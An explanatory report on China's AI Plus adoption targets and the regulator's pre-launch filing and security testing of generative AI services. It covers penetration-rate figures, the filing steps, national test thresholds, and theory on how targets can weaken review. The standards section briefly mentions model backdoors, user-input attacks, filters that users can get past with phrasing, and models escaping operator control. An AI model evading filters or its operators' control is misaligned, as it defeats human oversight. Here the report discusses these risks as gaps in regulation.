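# AI deployment targets and safety review in China's state-directed AI rollout

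## What has China's government ordered to be done with AI, and who answers for it?

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for putting artificial intelligence to use across the economy, public services and government offices. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025 and set a goal for a broad class of AI products to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Ministries, provinces and cities have since published their own figures. These are all deployment targets, meaning numbers or dates that a government sets for how widely people and firms should use a technology.

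The same government also requires pre-deployment review, a set of checks that a product must pass before its provider may offer it to users. Since 2022, companies have had to report certain algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and many public-facing generative AI services face a heavier procedure that includes official testing. Chinese officials' instructions to spread AI quickly and to check it first can conflict, most obviously when a deadline arrives before the check is complete. They can also help each other, since a hospital or a bank may be more willing to buy a product that a regulator has already examined. How much pressure the targets put on the review process depends on what they count and what happens to an official who misses one, and both are less clear than the headlines about 70% suggest.

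### How an order becomes someone's job

China's central leaders usually publish the goals for a programme like this and leave ministries and local governments to carry it out. Ministries write plans for their sectors, provinces write plans for their territory, and cities and counties then write their own. The State Council (2025) addressed its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* to every provincial government and every ministry. "Opinions" here are policy instructions to other parts of the state, not a statute, and a private company breaks no law by ignoring them. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination and told regions and departments to fit the work to local conditions.

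Such instructions matter because of how officials are promoted. The Communist Party controls appointments, and leaders at each level appraise those at the level below, partly with scorecards of targets. Some targets count for much more than others. A lower government undertakes to meet binding targets, and its superiors inspect whether it has. Since 2006, China's five-year plans have marked figures such as energy use per unit of output as binding. A soft target gives a direction. Meeting it may earn some points or a line in the annual report, and missing it usually has little consequence. Breaching a veto target cancels an official's credit for everything else, including credit toward promotion. Birth limits used to be the best-known example, and many places have treated social unrest and deadly industrial accidents the same way.

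A target's formal label does not fully determine how officials treat it. Planners class economic growth as an "expected" target, not a binding one, yet local leaders competed over it for decades. Scholars still disagree about how much growth helped officials win promotion. Officials also watch what the top leadership keeps repeating, which includes AI Plus. In late 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a document on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth through advanced technology. *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), a long article in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), highlighted the document's call to carry out AI Plus in full.

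The Opinions don't classify the 70% target or set a penalty for missing it, so on paper it is closest to a soft target. It is unclear how much it counts in any particular mayor's appraisal. Where a fatal accident is a veto matter, a mayor formally has more to lose from one such accident than from a disappointing adoption figure. This gives safety some protection, but only against harms large and visible enough to count in the appraisal.

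Responsibility is more specific at lower levels of government. Hunan Provincial People's Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) lists the responsible departments after each task. For AI in dangerous work such as coal mining and gas detection, the list starts with the emergency management department and the energy bureau. A note after the first task makes every city and prefecture government responsible for carrying out the tasks that follow as well.

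Sichuan has adopted the general rule that whoever manages an industry must manage its use of AI. Provincial officials presented it at a briefing in May 2026, according to 徐 (2026) in *四川“人工智能+”一号创新工程*. The wording closely follows a rule in China's Work Safety Law that whoever manages an industry must manage its safety. A provincial transport or health department is therefore responsible for both safety and the use of AI in its industry. "Manage" could mean promote or restrain, and the department has to work out which.

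### Speed and caution in one document

The State Council released the Opinions, dated 21 August 2025, on 26 August. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The verb "accelerate" appears on nearly every page, and much of the text lists things to encourage, including crop breeding, smart machine tools, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, companionship apps, and the use of AI in public tenders.

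In Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025), Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the NDRC, took the same tone, calling the next one to two years a "critical window" for deployment. The commission also issued a roadmap for the programme that week. According to Zhu, in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*, the commission offered funding and reforms and promised to prevent "disorderly competition". The planners apparently expected local governments to rush to join.

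The Opinions also contain an instruction to refine "application trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems". In Chinese policy, fault tolerance usually means shielding officials and firms from blame when they try something new in good faith and it fails. This is sensible protection for people who would otherwise avoid any new technology. It also reduces the consequences for those who make mistakes, and the State Council did not say in that passage which mistakes would not be excused.

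The same text also calls for caution. The State Council wants AI to enter government work "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion", which the authorities spelled out in separate guidelines later in 2025. It also uses the word "orderly" for assisted diagnosis and health insurance. A full item on security lists opaque models, hallucinations (fluent but false output) and biased algorithms as risks, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council also wants AI to improve safety through workplace inspection and disaster prevention.

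Review gets one short sentence, an instruction to "optimize AI-related security assessment and filing management systems". Regulators could do that by testing more thoroughly or by shortening the queue. An official in a hurry and an official worried about harm could therefore both cite the sentence, and much of the later argument about review depends on which of them prevails.

### What the 70% counts

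The State Council's 70% target for 2027 applies to the spread of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents", though people often read it as the share of China's population that should be using AI. Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. An agent is software that plans and carries out a multi-step task for its user. The State Council's Chinese original (国务院, 2025) is broader, covering the spread of "terminals, agents and other applications".

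Official media have also been imprecise about this. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the official Science and Technology Daily, wrote that AI applications in six priority areas would have more than 70% adoption, which applies the percentage to the fields instead of the products. Fifteen months after the Opinions came out, Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) identified the products correctly but reported that adoption "could pass 90 percent" by 2030. The "could," which is not in the Chinese sentence, makes it sound like a forecast.

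The Opinions do not define the denominator for their penetration rates, though the State Council may have a working definition. A penetration rate is the share of some group that has adopted something, so it means little until the group is known. If seven in ten phones sold in 2027 can run an AI model, the rate based on sales is 70%. The rate based on phones in use would be lower, because people keep a phone for several years, and the rate based on households would be different again. For agents, it is hard even to guess whether the natural unit is users, companies, tasks or something else.

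For comparison, 经济日报 reported that more than 700 million people in China used generative AI in the first half of 2026. That is about half the population. China would still have some way to go in the remaining year if the target were a share of people, but it could be close or far off if the target were based on a count of products.

The vagueness affects safety review. A phone maker that adds an assistant, a mine that buys an inspection robot and a city office that installs an agent could all raise the rate, but these products do not all go through the same checks. An official who needs a higher number therefore has some freedom to seek it from the products that face the lightest checks.

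### How the numbers multiply on the way down

The central document has two headline percentages, while the ministries' plans have many more figures, most of them counts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies issued the largest of these plans, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, they want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical application scenarios in wide use, and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. A "scenario" is a particular use, such as spotting defects on a production line.

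A target count like this puts different pressure on people than a target rate does. The ministries will select the 1,000 benchmark enterprises, so they can always reach that number, even if some of the firms don't deserve the title. The goal for scenarios is even looser, because the paragraph that sets it gives no threshold for when a scenario counts as widespread.

The CAC, which reviews generative AI services, is also one of the eight bodies that issued the plan to get AI into factories. That makes it part of the deployment drive, though its signature shouldn't be given too much weight because Chinese agencies routinely co-sign one another's plans. Its involvement may also partly explain why the plan calls for safety assessments of self-driving vehicles and a graded system for managing agents.

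Other ministry figures followed during 2026:

- AI coding tools and development platforms should reach more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, alongside 100 benchmark applications of agent-based software, as 闫 (2026), in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*, reported.
- A national pool of AI service providers, companies that install and adapt AI for others, should have 3,000 members by the end of 2027. Chu (2026), in *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers*, added that each province with a national AI pilot zone should contribute at least 100.

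The circular on service providers also suggests rewarding the first buyers and compensating them for the risks they take. The energy sector has its own plan, which runs to 2030. *Implementation Opinions*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists replacing dangerous or labour-intensive tasks in coal mining and offshore drilling among its aims. A deployment target could save lives there if the machines work.

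Provinces have mostly kept the State Council's measure and changed the number. Hunan set its target for 2027 at over 75%, five points above the central government's. Less than three months later, the mayor of Changsha, the provincial capital, gave the same 75% as his city's goal in an interview with the Hunan Daily (湖南日报), *乘智而上为发展赋能* (2026). He also promised an AI industry of more than 100 billion yuan by 2027. The province's target is 120 billion, so it is relying on Changsha for most of it.

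Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, set the 70% target for 2026, a year before the national date, and a target of over 80% for 2027. Both are in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the action plan from the municipal government's general office (重庆市人民政府办公厅). Chongqing's 2030 target, set in the municipal government's (重庆市人民政府) five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), matches the national figure, as does Sichuan's.

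| Government | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | – | over 70% | over 90% |
| Hunan | – | over 75% | over 90% |
| Changsha | – | over 75% | – |
| Chongqing | over 70% | over 80% | over 90% |
| Sichuan | – | – | over 90% |

At least two provincial-level governments set higher targets than the State Council did, and one of them, Chongqing, also set an earlier deadline. Chinese officials call this habit "adding weight at every level". The additions here are modest, five or ten percentage points, and they disappear by 2030, when there is little room left above 90%. An 80% target in one place and a 75% target in the other can be compared only if Chongqing and Hunan count the same things. Chongqing's deadline is clearer. It published its plan in mid-December 2025, which gave its districts and departments about a year, ending this month, to reach 70%.

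### The NDRC's 80%

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported, citing NDRC data, that the overall penetration rate of AI in China's "key industries" had passed 80%. This could be read as China meeting its 70% target a year early.

That conclusion would be wrong because the 2027 target concerns the spread of terminals, agents and similar applications, while the NDRC's figure concerns AI in certain industries. Xinhua's article doesn't specify the industries, the unit of measurement or the threshold for what counts as use. One camera that checks welds might be enough for a company, or even a whole industry, to count as using AI.

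Other official statistics reported in 2026 are far lower, and it is clearer what they count. In March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30% of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026) from RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. In October a spokesman for the National Bureau of Statistics put AI adoption in larger manufacturers' key scenarios at just over one third, according to *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026), a wire story on the financial news site 东方财富网. 经济日报 gave the fullest figures, reporting that at the end of September AI was used in a little over a third of key scenarios and by more than 30% of larger manufacturing firms, and that 10.6% of firms used large models. "Larger" means above an official revenue threshold, so these figures exclude small workshops,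 where use is probably lower.

The 80% and 30% figures could both be true. Suppose there were ten industries with 100 firms each, and 38 firms used AI in each of eight industries while none did in the other two. Then 80% of the industries would use AI, but only about 30% of the firms would. The NDRC may have used a different method, such as choosing a handful of advanced sectors and counting firms within them. A government can report very different penetration rates depending on what it chooses to count. The same Economic Daily article gives another high figure, saying that AI has entered more than 70% of business scenarios in China's top grade of smart factories.

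The firm-level figures are the better guide to how far AI has spread through Chinese industry. They are also consistent with comments made in November by Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center. According to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), he said manufacturers struggle to deploy AI at scale because of cost, varied production conditions and strict demands on data and reliability. If four-fifths of key industry had adopted AI deeply, it would have largely overcome those obstacles. The gap between 30% and the plans' targets is one reason to expect the pressure on local officials to grow before 2027.

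### The promises of November 2026

Yang's remarks appeared in coverage of an NDRC news conference on 3 November, at which the commission set out its plans for AI Plus up to 2030. The business news outlet Yicai reported the details in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's innovation and high-tech department, said the commission would deepen and extend the programme and add detail to the plans for key sectors. It would start with work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. It would also write a guide that classifies uses of AI and keep building pilot bases, shared facilities where firms can try out AI for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. Using machines for the dangerous work prevents the most injuries, but faults there can also do the most harm.

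Wang also said that China would strengthen AI regulation between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua. The State Council had already called for better AI laws and progress on legislation in its 2025 Opinions. Xinhua's report gives no specific date or number for the plan and describes no new rules, while the officials responsible for spreading AI already have numerical targets for 2027.

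## What must a generative AI service pass before the public can use it?

A company usually has to file or register with the CAC or one of its provincial offices before it offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public. The requirements depend mostly on whose model it uses. If it runs its own model or an adapted one, officials test the product and the company waits for a filing number. If it builds an app on a model that someone else has already filed, it can use a simpler local registration. Many companies also have to complete an older algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork.

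It is hard to tell from the regulations alone what a service must pass before launch. Chinese regulators first wrote the filing duty as something a company does after launch, and the wording on timing has barely changed since. But officials and app stores have changed how they apply the duty.

### How a report after launch became a test before it

At the end of 2021, the CAC and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) provides an English translation. Under Article 24, certain providers must report a service within ten working days of starting it. Officials then have 30 working days to accept the filing if the documents are complete, or explain why if something is missing. They can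 separately assess an algorithm and order corrections, but Article 25 does not let them reject a complete filing over its contents.

The CAC published the first 30 filings from its algorithm registry in August 2022. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found that they contained almost no useful detail. The social media company Weibo, for example, explained its list of trending searches as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could have guessed. Companies gave the regulator more information in private, because the registry's user manual required them to name each dataset they had trained on and to upload an assessment of their own security. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over the algorithm itself.

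The next set of rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022; English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws), took effect in January 2023. They covered "deep synthesis", a term broad enough to include most software that generates text, images, audio or video. The regulators repeated the filing duty and extended it to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu, for example, has one filing for the consumer version of its ERNIE chatbot and another for the version it sells to businesses.

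Article 13 of the same rules probably changed the timing of filing more than the filing articles did. It requires app stores to check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its filing and security assessment, and to refuse or remove products that break the rules. Stores make that check before listing an app, so a company that planned to file in the ten days after launch could be unable to launch. The law firm Zhong Lun reported in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)* that the major stores had begun reviewing generative AI apps in advance. On 31 July 2023 one leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China. It mentioned a licence from the industry ministry, so a missing algorithm filing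 may have been only part of the problem.

In April 2023, the CAC proposed rules specifically for generative AI. Article 6 of AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final version, which took effect that August, omits the word "before". Article 17 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and to file under the 2022 provisions, which set a ten-day period after launch. The drafters also removed a proposed fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

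The written rule became softer between April and July, while the actual procedure became harder. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided companies through the procedure. They described a "dual" system. The old algorithm filing still existed and was fairly easy, but the authorities had added a second procedure for generative AI, in which officials tested the model directly, often more than once. Article 17 does not describe this second procedure. One of the lawyers said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

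An early check had some legal basis. Rules from 2018 require a provider to assess its own security when it launches a service that can influence public opinion, and again if a jump in users or a change of technology alters that influence. But the police and the industry ministry also ran their own security assessments, and in 2023 lawyers were unsure how these would fit together. By 2026, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* stated without qualification that providers covered by the filing rules must finish the required steps before launch. That goes further than the text of Article 17, but it is sound advice for any company that wants to stay in the app stores.

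### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China, but not companies that only use the technology internally. Covered services must file if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

None of the three sets of rules defines that phrase. Lawyers take its meaning from the 2018 rules, which list forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreams and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). The 2018 rules also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to act. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously fit, but Han Kun advised reading the phrase broadly, to include almost any service that is open to an unspecified audience or lets people post or comment. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*,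 by 王 and 杨 of the law firm Guantao, gives much the same advice.

A company that sells to businesses may still fall under the rules. If a shop buys a customer service bot and puts it on its website, the public is using it. A test version with many users may also count as public use, and so may an app that simply wraps someone else's model, according to Han Kun.

Whether a service must file depends on how many people it might influence and has little to do with how badly a mistake could hurt one of them. A public app that writes birthday poems may well need to file, while a factory can use a far more consequential model internally without filing.

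### The full filing, step by step

Officials in Guangzhou have published a guide to the full procedure, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It sets out six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet office and collects a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the official assessment points.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
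4. It sends the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials read the documents and test the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the national CAC. If not, the company changes the documents or the model, following their comments, and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents and carries out a technical evaluation of its own. It then either issues a filing number or sends the company back to start the filing again.

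The documents include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the company's instructions to the people who labelled its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with content filters on and one with them off. The unfiltered account lets officials see what the model itself would produce. This matters because a weak model behind a strict filter can look safe until a user finds a phrase that the filter misses.

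The prompts officials type into those accounts are not public. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise all expected content control to be the main concern. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run the tests, but did not name them. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the papers, and about whether a company applies on its own initiative or waits for the CAC to ask. Practice may have differed between provinces. According to the Guangzhou guide, companies in Guangdong apply on their own initiative and the province does its own testing.

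The loop in step five can take a long time because a company may need several rounds of fine-tuning (further training to change a model's behaviour) before officials accept the result. Han Kun reported that even the simpler algorithm filing, which has a legal limit of 30 working days for complete documents, typically took two to three months in 2023 because officials kept asking for corrections.

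After accepting a filing, the regulator publishes the service's name and filing number. The lawyers told Bit Wise that officials appear to stay in contact with providers afterward, much as they do with social media platforms. If this is right, supervision continues after the filing, and a company can't safely remove its filters once it has the number.

### What counts as a pass

Companies can prepare for the self-assessment because its criteria are published in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced an earlier technical document as the main reference. The letters "GB/T" mark it as recommended, so it isn't legally binding, but Legal 500 notes that regulators widely use such standards to judge compliance. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

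CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31.

| Group of risks | Kinds | Examples | Minimum questions for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
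| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | gross inaccuracy, answers that don't help | 20 |

Assessors test the model by drawing at least 1,000 questions at random and having people judge the answers, then repeat the test using software to judge them. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The drafters define "model-generated content" as output that nobody has processed further, so the 90% threshold appears to apply to the model without its filters. This reading would be consistent with Guangzhou officials' request for an unfiltered account. It would also make the threshold less lax than it looks, since a filter may catch many of the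 remaining failures before users see them.

The company then has to show that its model refuses the right questions. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and assessors sample at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass simply by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

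Some of the other requirements concern what goes into the model and what surrounds it:

- The company must avoid any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
- When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 training items of each type, such as text or images, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it at least once a week.

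Judging by the question counts, the drafters cared most about the first two groups, which account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the minimums for each kind require. The refusal test also has to cover only those two groups. Gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness together need just 40 questions. Because there is one pass mark for everything, if a company has the minimum 2,000 questions, its model could fail all 40 and lose about two percentage points.

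The standard also requires providers to take technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor checks whether their documents describe such measures. But it sets no accuracy score, and providers don't have to show how often their models are right. No one tests how the product performs after a month in a clinic or a tax office, where people may ask questions its designers didn't anticipate. For medical, financial and other sensitive uses, the provider needs protections "appropriate to the level of risk", which the assessor also checks mainly through documents.

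The standard has even less on dangerous capabilities. Its list of 31 risks doesn't include help with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or escaping an operator's control. A question about making a weapon could come under "other content prohibited by laws" or harm to health, so a company might include some in its tests. But those questions would only test whether a model gives a bad answer when asked directly, not what it can do when a skilled person pushes it. The gap is clearest with agents, since one that deletes the wrong files may not have written anything forbidden. Agents are one of the products that the State Council wants in use almost everywhere by 2030.

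The test covers more than censorship. Companies must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), audit their code, watch for attacks through user input and protect children. Some of these measures would help in almost any kind of accident. But the numerical requirements are overwhelmingly about what the model says, and a company short of time will work on those first. CSET's translators also question how far regulators can enforce the stricter demands, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

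### One company, two products

Suppose a company in Guangzhou makes a study app for university students. The first version sends each question to a large model that a big technology firm has already filed, and shows the student the reply.

The company probably needs its own algorithm filing. Zhong Lun advised in 2023 that a business that buys the technology and offers it to users must file as a service provider, whether or not its supplier has filed. The company submits details about itself, then the algorithm, then the app.

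A company whose app directly calls a filed model can meet the generative AI requirement by registering with the local internet office. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company can skip the security assessment report, which is the largest piece of work, but must still submit blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. If the office approves, the company gets a launch number and must name the model in the app.

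A year later, to save money and improve its answers, the company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on thousands of past exam papers and runs it on its own servers. Students may not notice any difference, but the company now has to go through the full filing because it is no longer calling a model that the regulator has accepted.

Suppose a developer writes 2,000 test questions and tries 1,000 of them on its model. Reviewers judge 880 of the answers acceptable, 20 fewer than the required 900. More safety training raises the number to 940, but the model now refuses 24 of 300 harmless questions, when the limit is 15. The engineers adjust it again. Once the model passes, provincial officials test it with their own questions and may send it back. After that, the file goes to Beijing.

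These numbers are invented, but developers are familiar with the trade-off between unsafe answers and needless refusals. The extra scrutiny also makes some sense, because fine-tuning a model on harmless material can weaken its safety training. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that an adapted model behaves like the original.

The boundary between the two routes is less clear than the example suggests. The CAC offers registration to apps that "directly" call a filed model. Two guides from companies that advise on Chinese compliance differ slightly on where the boundary lies. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* says a company needs the full filing if it has developed or "significantly" modified the model, while Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* says a product that directly uses a filed model will "likely" need registration only. It is unclear which route applies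 to a company that fine-tunes lightly on its supplier's platform. A company that leaves the model unchanged but gives it long hidden instructions to behave like a therapist would seem, on the plain wording, to qualify for registration, even though its product could be riskier than the study app.

### New categories in 2026

The CAC has begun to separately identify products other than website chatbots. In its notice for September and October 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, it reported 133 new filings, including three for generative AI running on phones and one for "human-like" interaction.

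A model that runs on a phone is hard to supervise because it can keep working offline, where the provider can't see what it produces. The national standard therefore requires the phone to carry a safety module that checks output against keywords and keeps logs. The phone must also fetch new keyword lists and security settings when it reconnects, and users must activate the service through an official channel the first time. AI phones are among the devices that count toward the State Council's 70% target, so this small category could grow quickly.

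Human-like services are AI companions and similar products. The CAC's draft *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法* (2025) defined them as services that simulate a human personality and way of communicating to interact with people emotionally. Final rules took effect in July 2026. According to Legal 500, providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, guard against emotional dependence, protect minors and avoid manipulation. These rules address a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, so a sample of 1,000 single questions would be a poor way to find it.

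Separate measures on AI ethics review came into force in March 2026. Most organisations can have an internal committee do the review, but outside experts may also have to examine systems that influence human behaviour or that act with a high degree of autonomy where safety is at stake. These reviews could fill part of the gap in the national standard, depending on how seriously the committees take them.

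Regulators have also paid more attention to companies that skip the process. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign whose targets included services that had not filed, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

### Is it a licence?

Two well-known scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether firms need what amounts to a licence before launch. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote that regulators had in practice made registration "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise compared the two accounts and used the interviews with lawyers to judge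 which was more accurate.

The legal text supports Zhang. The rules use the word *bei'an*, which normally means putting something on record with an authority. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with administrative permits, so the drafters evidently distinguished between filing and permits. Some Chinese legal scholars want practice to move back toward the text. The law article *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* argues that the filing authority's duty should be to receive documents and check that the procedure is in order. 刘田龙 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds the legal nature of algorithm filing disputed and would treat it as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that records something without granting a right.

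The interviews mostly support Sheehan, at least for companies with their own models. Officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline until its developer changes it, powers that seem to amount to licensing. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but a company that has been adjusting for a year is no better off than one that was refused. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing well. It also fits registration better than it fits the full filing, though officials still decide at the end of registration whether to issue a number.

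Calling the process a filing rather than a licence has practical consequences. A formal licence would normally come with published criteria and written reasons for a refusal. Here, only the self-assessment has public criteria, and officials don't publish the cases they send back. The lawyers said the process changed constantly, so one company's experience in spring might not help another in summer. One of them said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the thorough review to a smaller group of high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing process and lower its cost to companies. A year later the State Council used the same verb in its AI Plus policy.

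The CAC could do much of this without changing the published rules or pass marks. If provincial testers who used to insist on three rounds of changes started accepting models after one, outsiders would probably first notice that approvals were coming faster.

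## Why would a target weaken a safety check?

A deployment target can weaken pre-deployment review even when officials are honest and diligent, because their time is limited and their superiors can see some results more easily than others. A mayor can count the firms that use AI much more easily than the harms that careful testing prevented, since a fault that never reaches the public leaves little evidence.

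Economists and political scientists have described several ways this imbalance could weaken a safety check. Their evidence comes from schools, hospitals, patent offices, polluting factories and Chinese villages, so it can only suggest what to expect from AI review. It also suggests when a target is likely to do no harm.

### Effort goes to what superiors can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account. Their model has a principal, who sets the rewards, and an agent, who does a job with several parts. One of their examples was a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right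 even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

In a simple version of their model, the principal can measure the first of two tasks exactly and can't measure the second at all. The best reward for each unit of effort on the first task is then:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the first and second tasks is worth to the principal. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of effort the second task loses when the agent puts one more unit into the first.

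Suppose the first task is promoting AI use and the second is reviewing it, and that an extra day of promotion is worth 3 and an extra day of review is worth 4. If each added day of promotion takes half a day from review, the best reward for a day of promotion is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1, a third of what it is worth. If it takes three-quarters of a day, the best reward is zero. A government that rewarded promotion at its full value would get too much promotion and too little review.

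A target can also strengthen a safety check. If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the first increases effort on both. A company that has to document its product thoroughly before a hospital will buy it may already have done much of the work for a safety review. So the theory implies that targets harm checks when the two compete for the same people's attention, not in every case.

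Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy was to divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. China does this to some extent, since the planning and industry ministries lead the AI rollout while the CAC runs the filings. Sichuan instead gives each industry's department both jobs.

### Firm orders and vague ones

Chinese local officials receive far more instructions than they can carry out. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, studied how officials choose which ones to follow. Officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, all of which their superiors could measure. They tended to ignore rules that protected villagers from the officials themselves, such as those against taking too much money or using force. Compliance with these rules was harder to measure.

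Scorecards can weight goals very unevenly. Birney (2013), in *Decentralization and Veiled Corruption under China's "Rule of Mandates"*, cites one county in Shanghai where growth in local industry was worth up to 33 points out of 200 and public education was worth 9. Birney argues that China's leaders rank their orders and let officials set aside a lower-ranked one, including a law, when it conflicts with a higher one. This makes neglect hard to police, because a superior who finds that officials didn't apply a law still has to work out whether they were lazy, corrupt, or correctly putting a higher-ranked order first.

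The same problem would arise if a provincial leader learned that testers were spending an afternoon on each chatbot instead of a week. The testers could reply that AI Plus took priority. In a later commentary, O'Brien considered the stronger possibility that the Chinese system of rule depends on officials being able to ignore many instructions without being punished. If so, a cursory review might not look like a failure to anyone in the hierarchy.

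AI filing combines firm and vague orders. Anyone can check whether a service has a filing number, but almost nobody outside the review office can see how thorough the testing was. Officials under pressure would therefore probably keep the formal step and test less thoroughly. They would probably cut the political tests last, because social stability has been a veto matter for decades, and a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content is dangerous to an official's career in a way that one with poor medical knowledge may not be.

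### When the number becomes the goal

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined what happened when the British government began to rate English health organisations against published targets, with managers' jobs at risk. They describe three kinds of gaming that were already familiar from Soviet industry:

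- Managers hold back this year so that planners won't raise next year's target.
- Performance bunches around the required level, and those who were doing better let it slip.
- People reach the target by sacrificing something that nobody measures.

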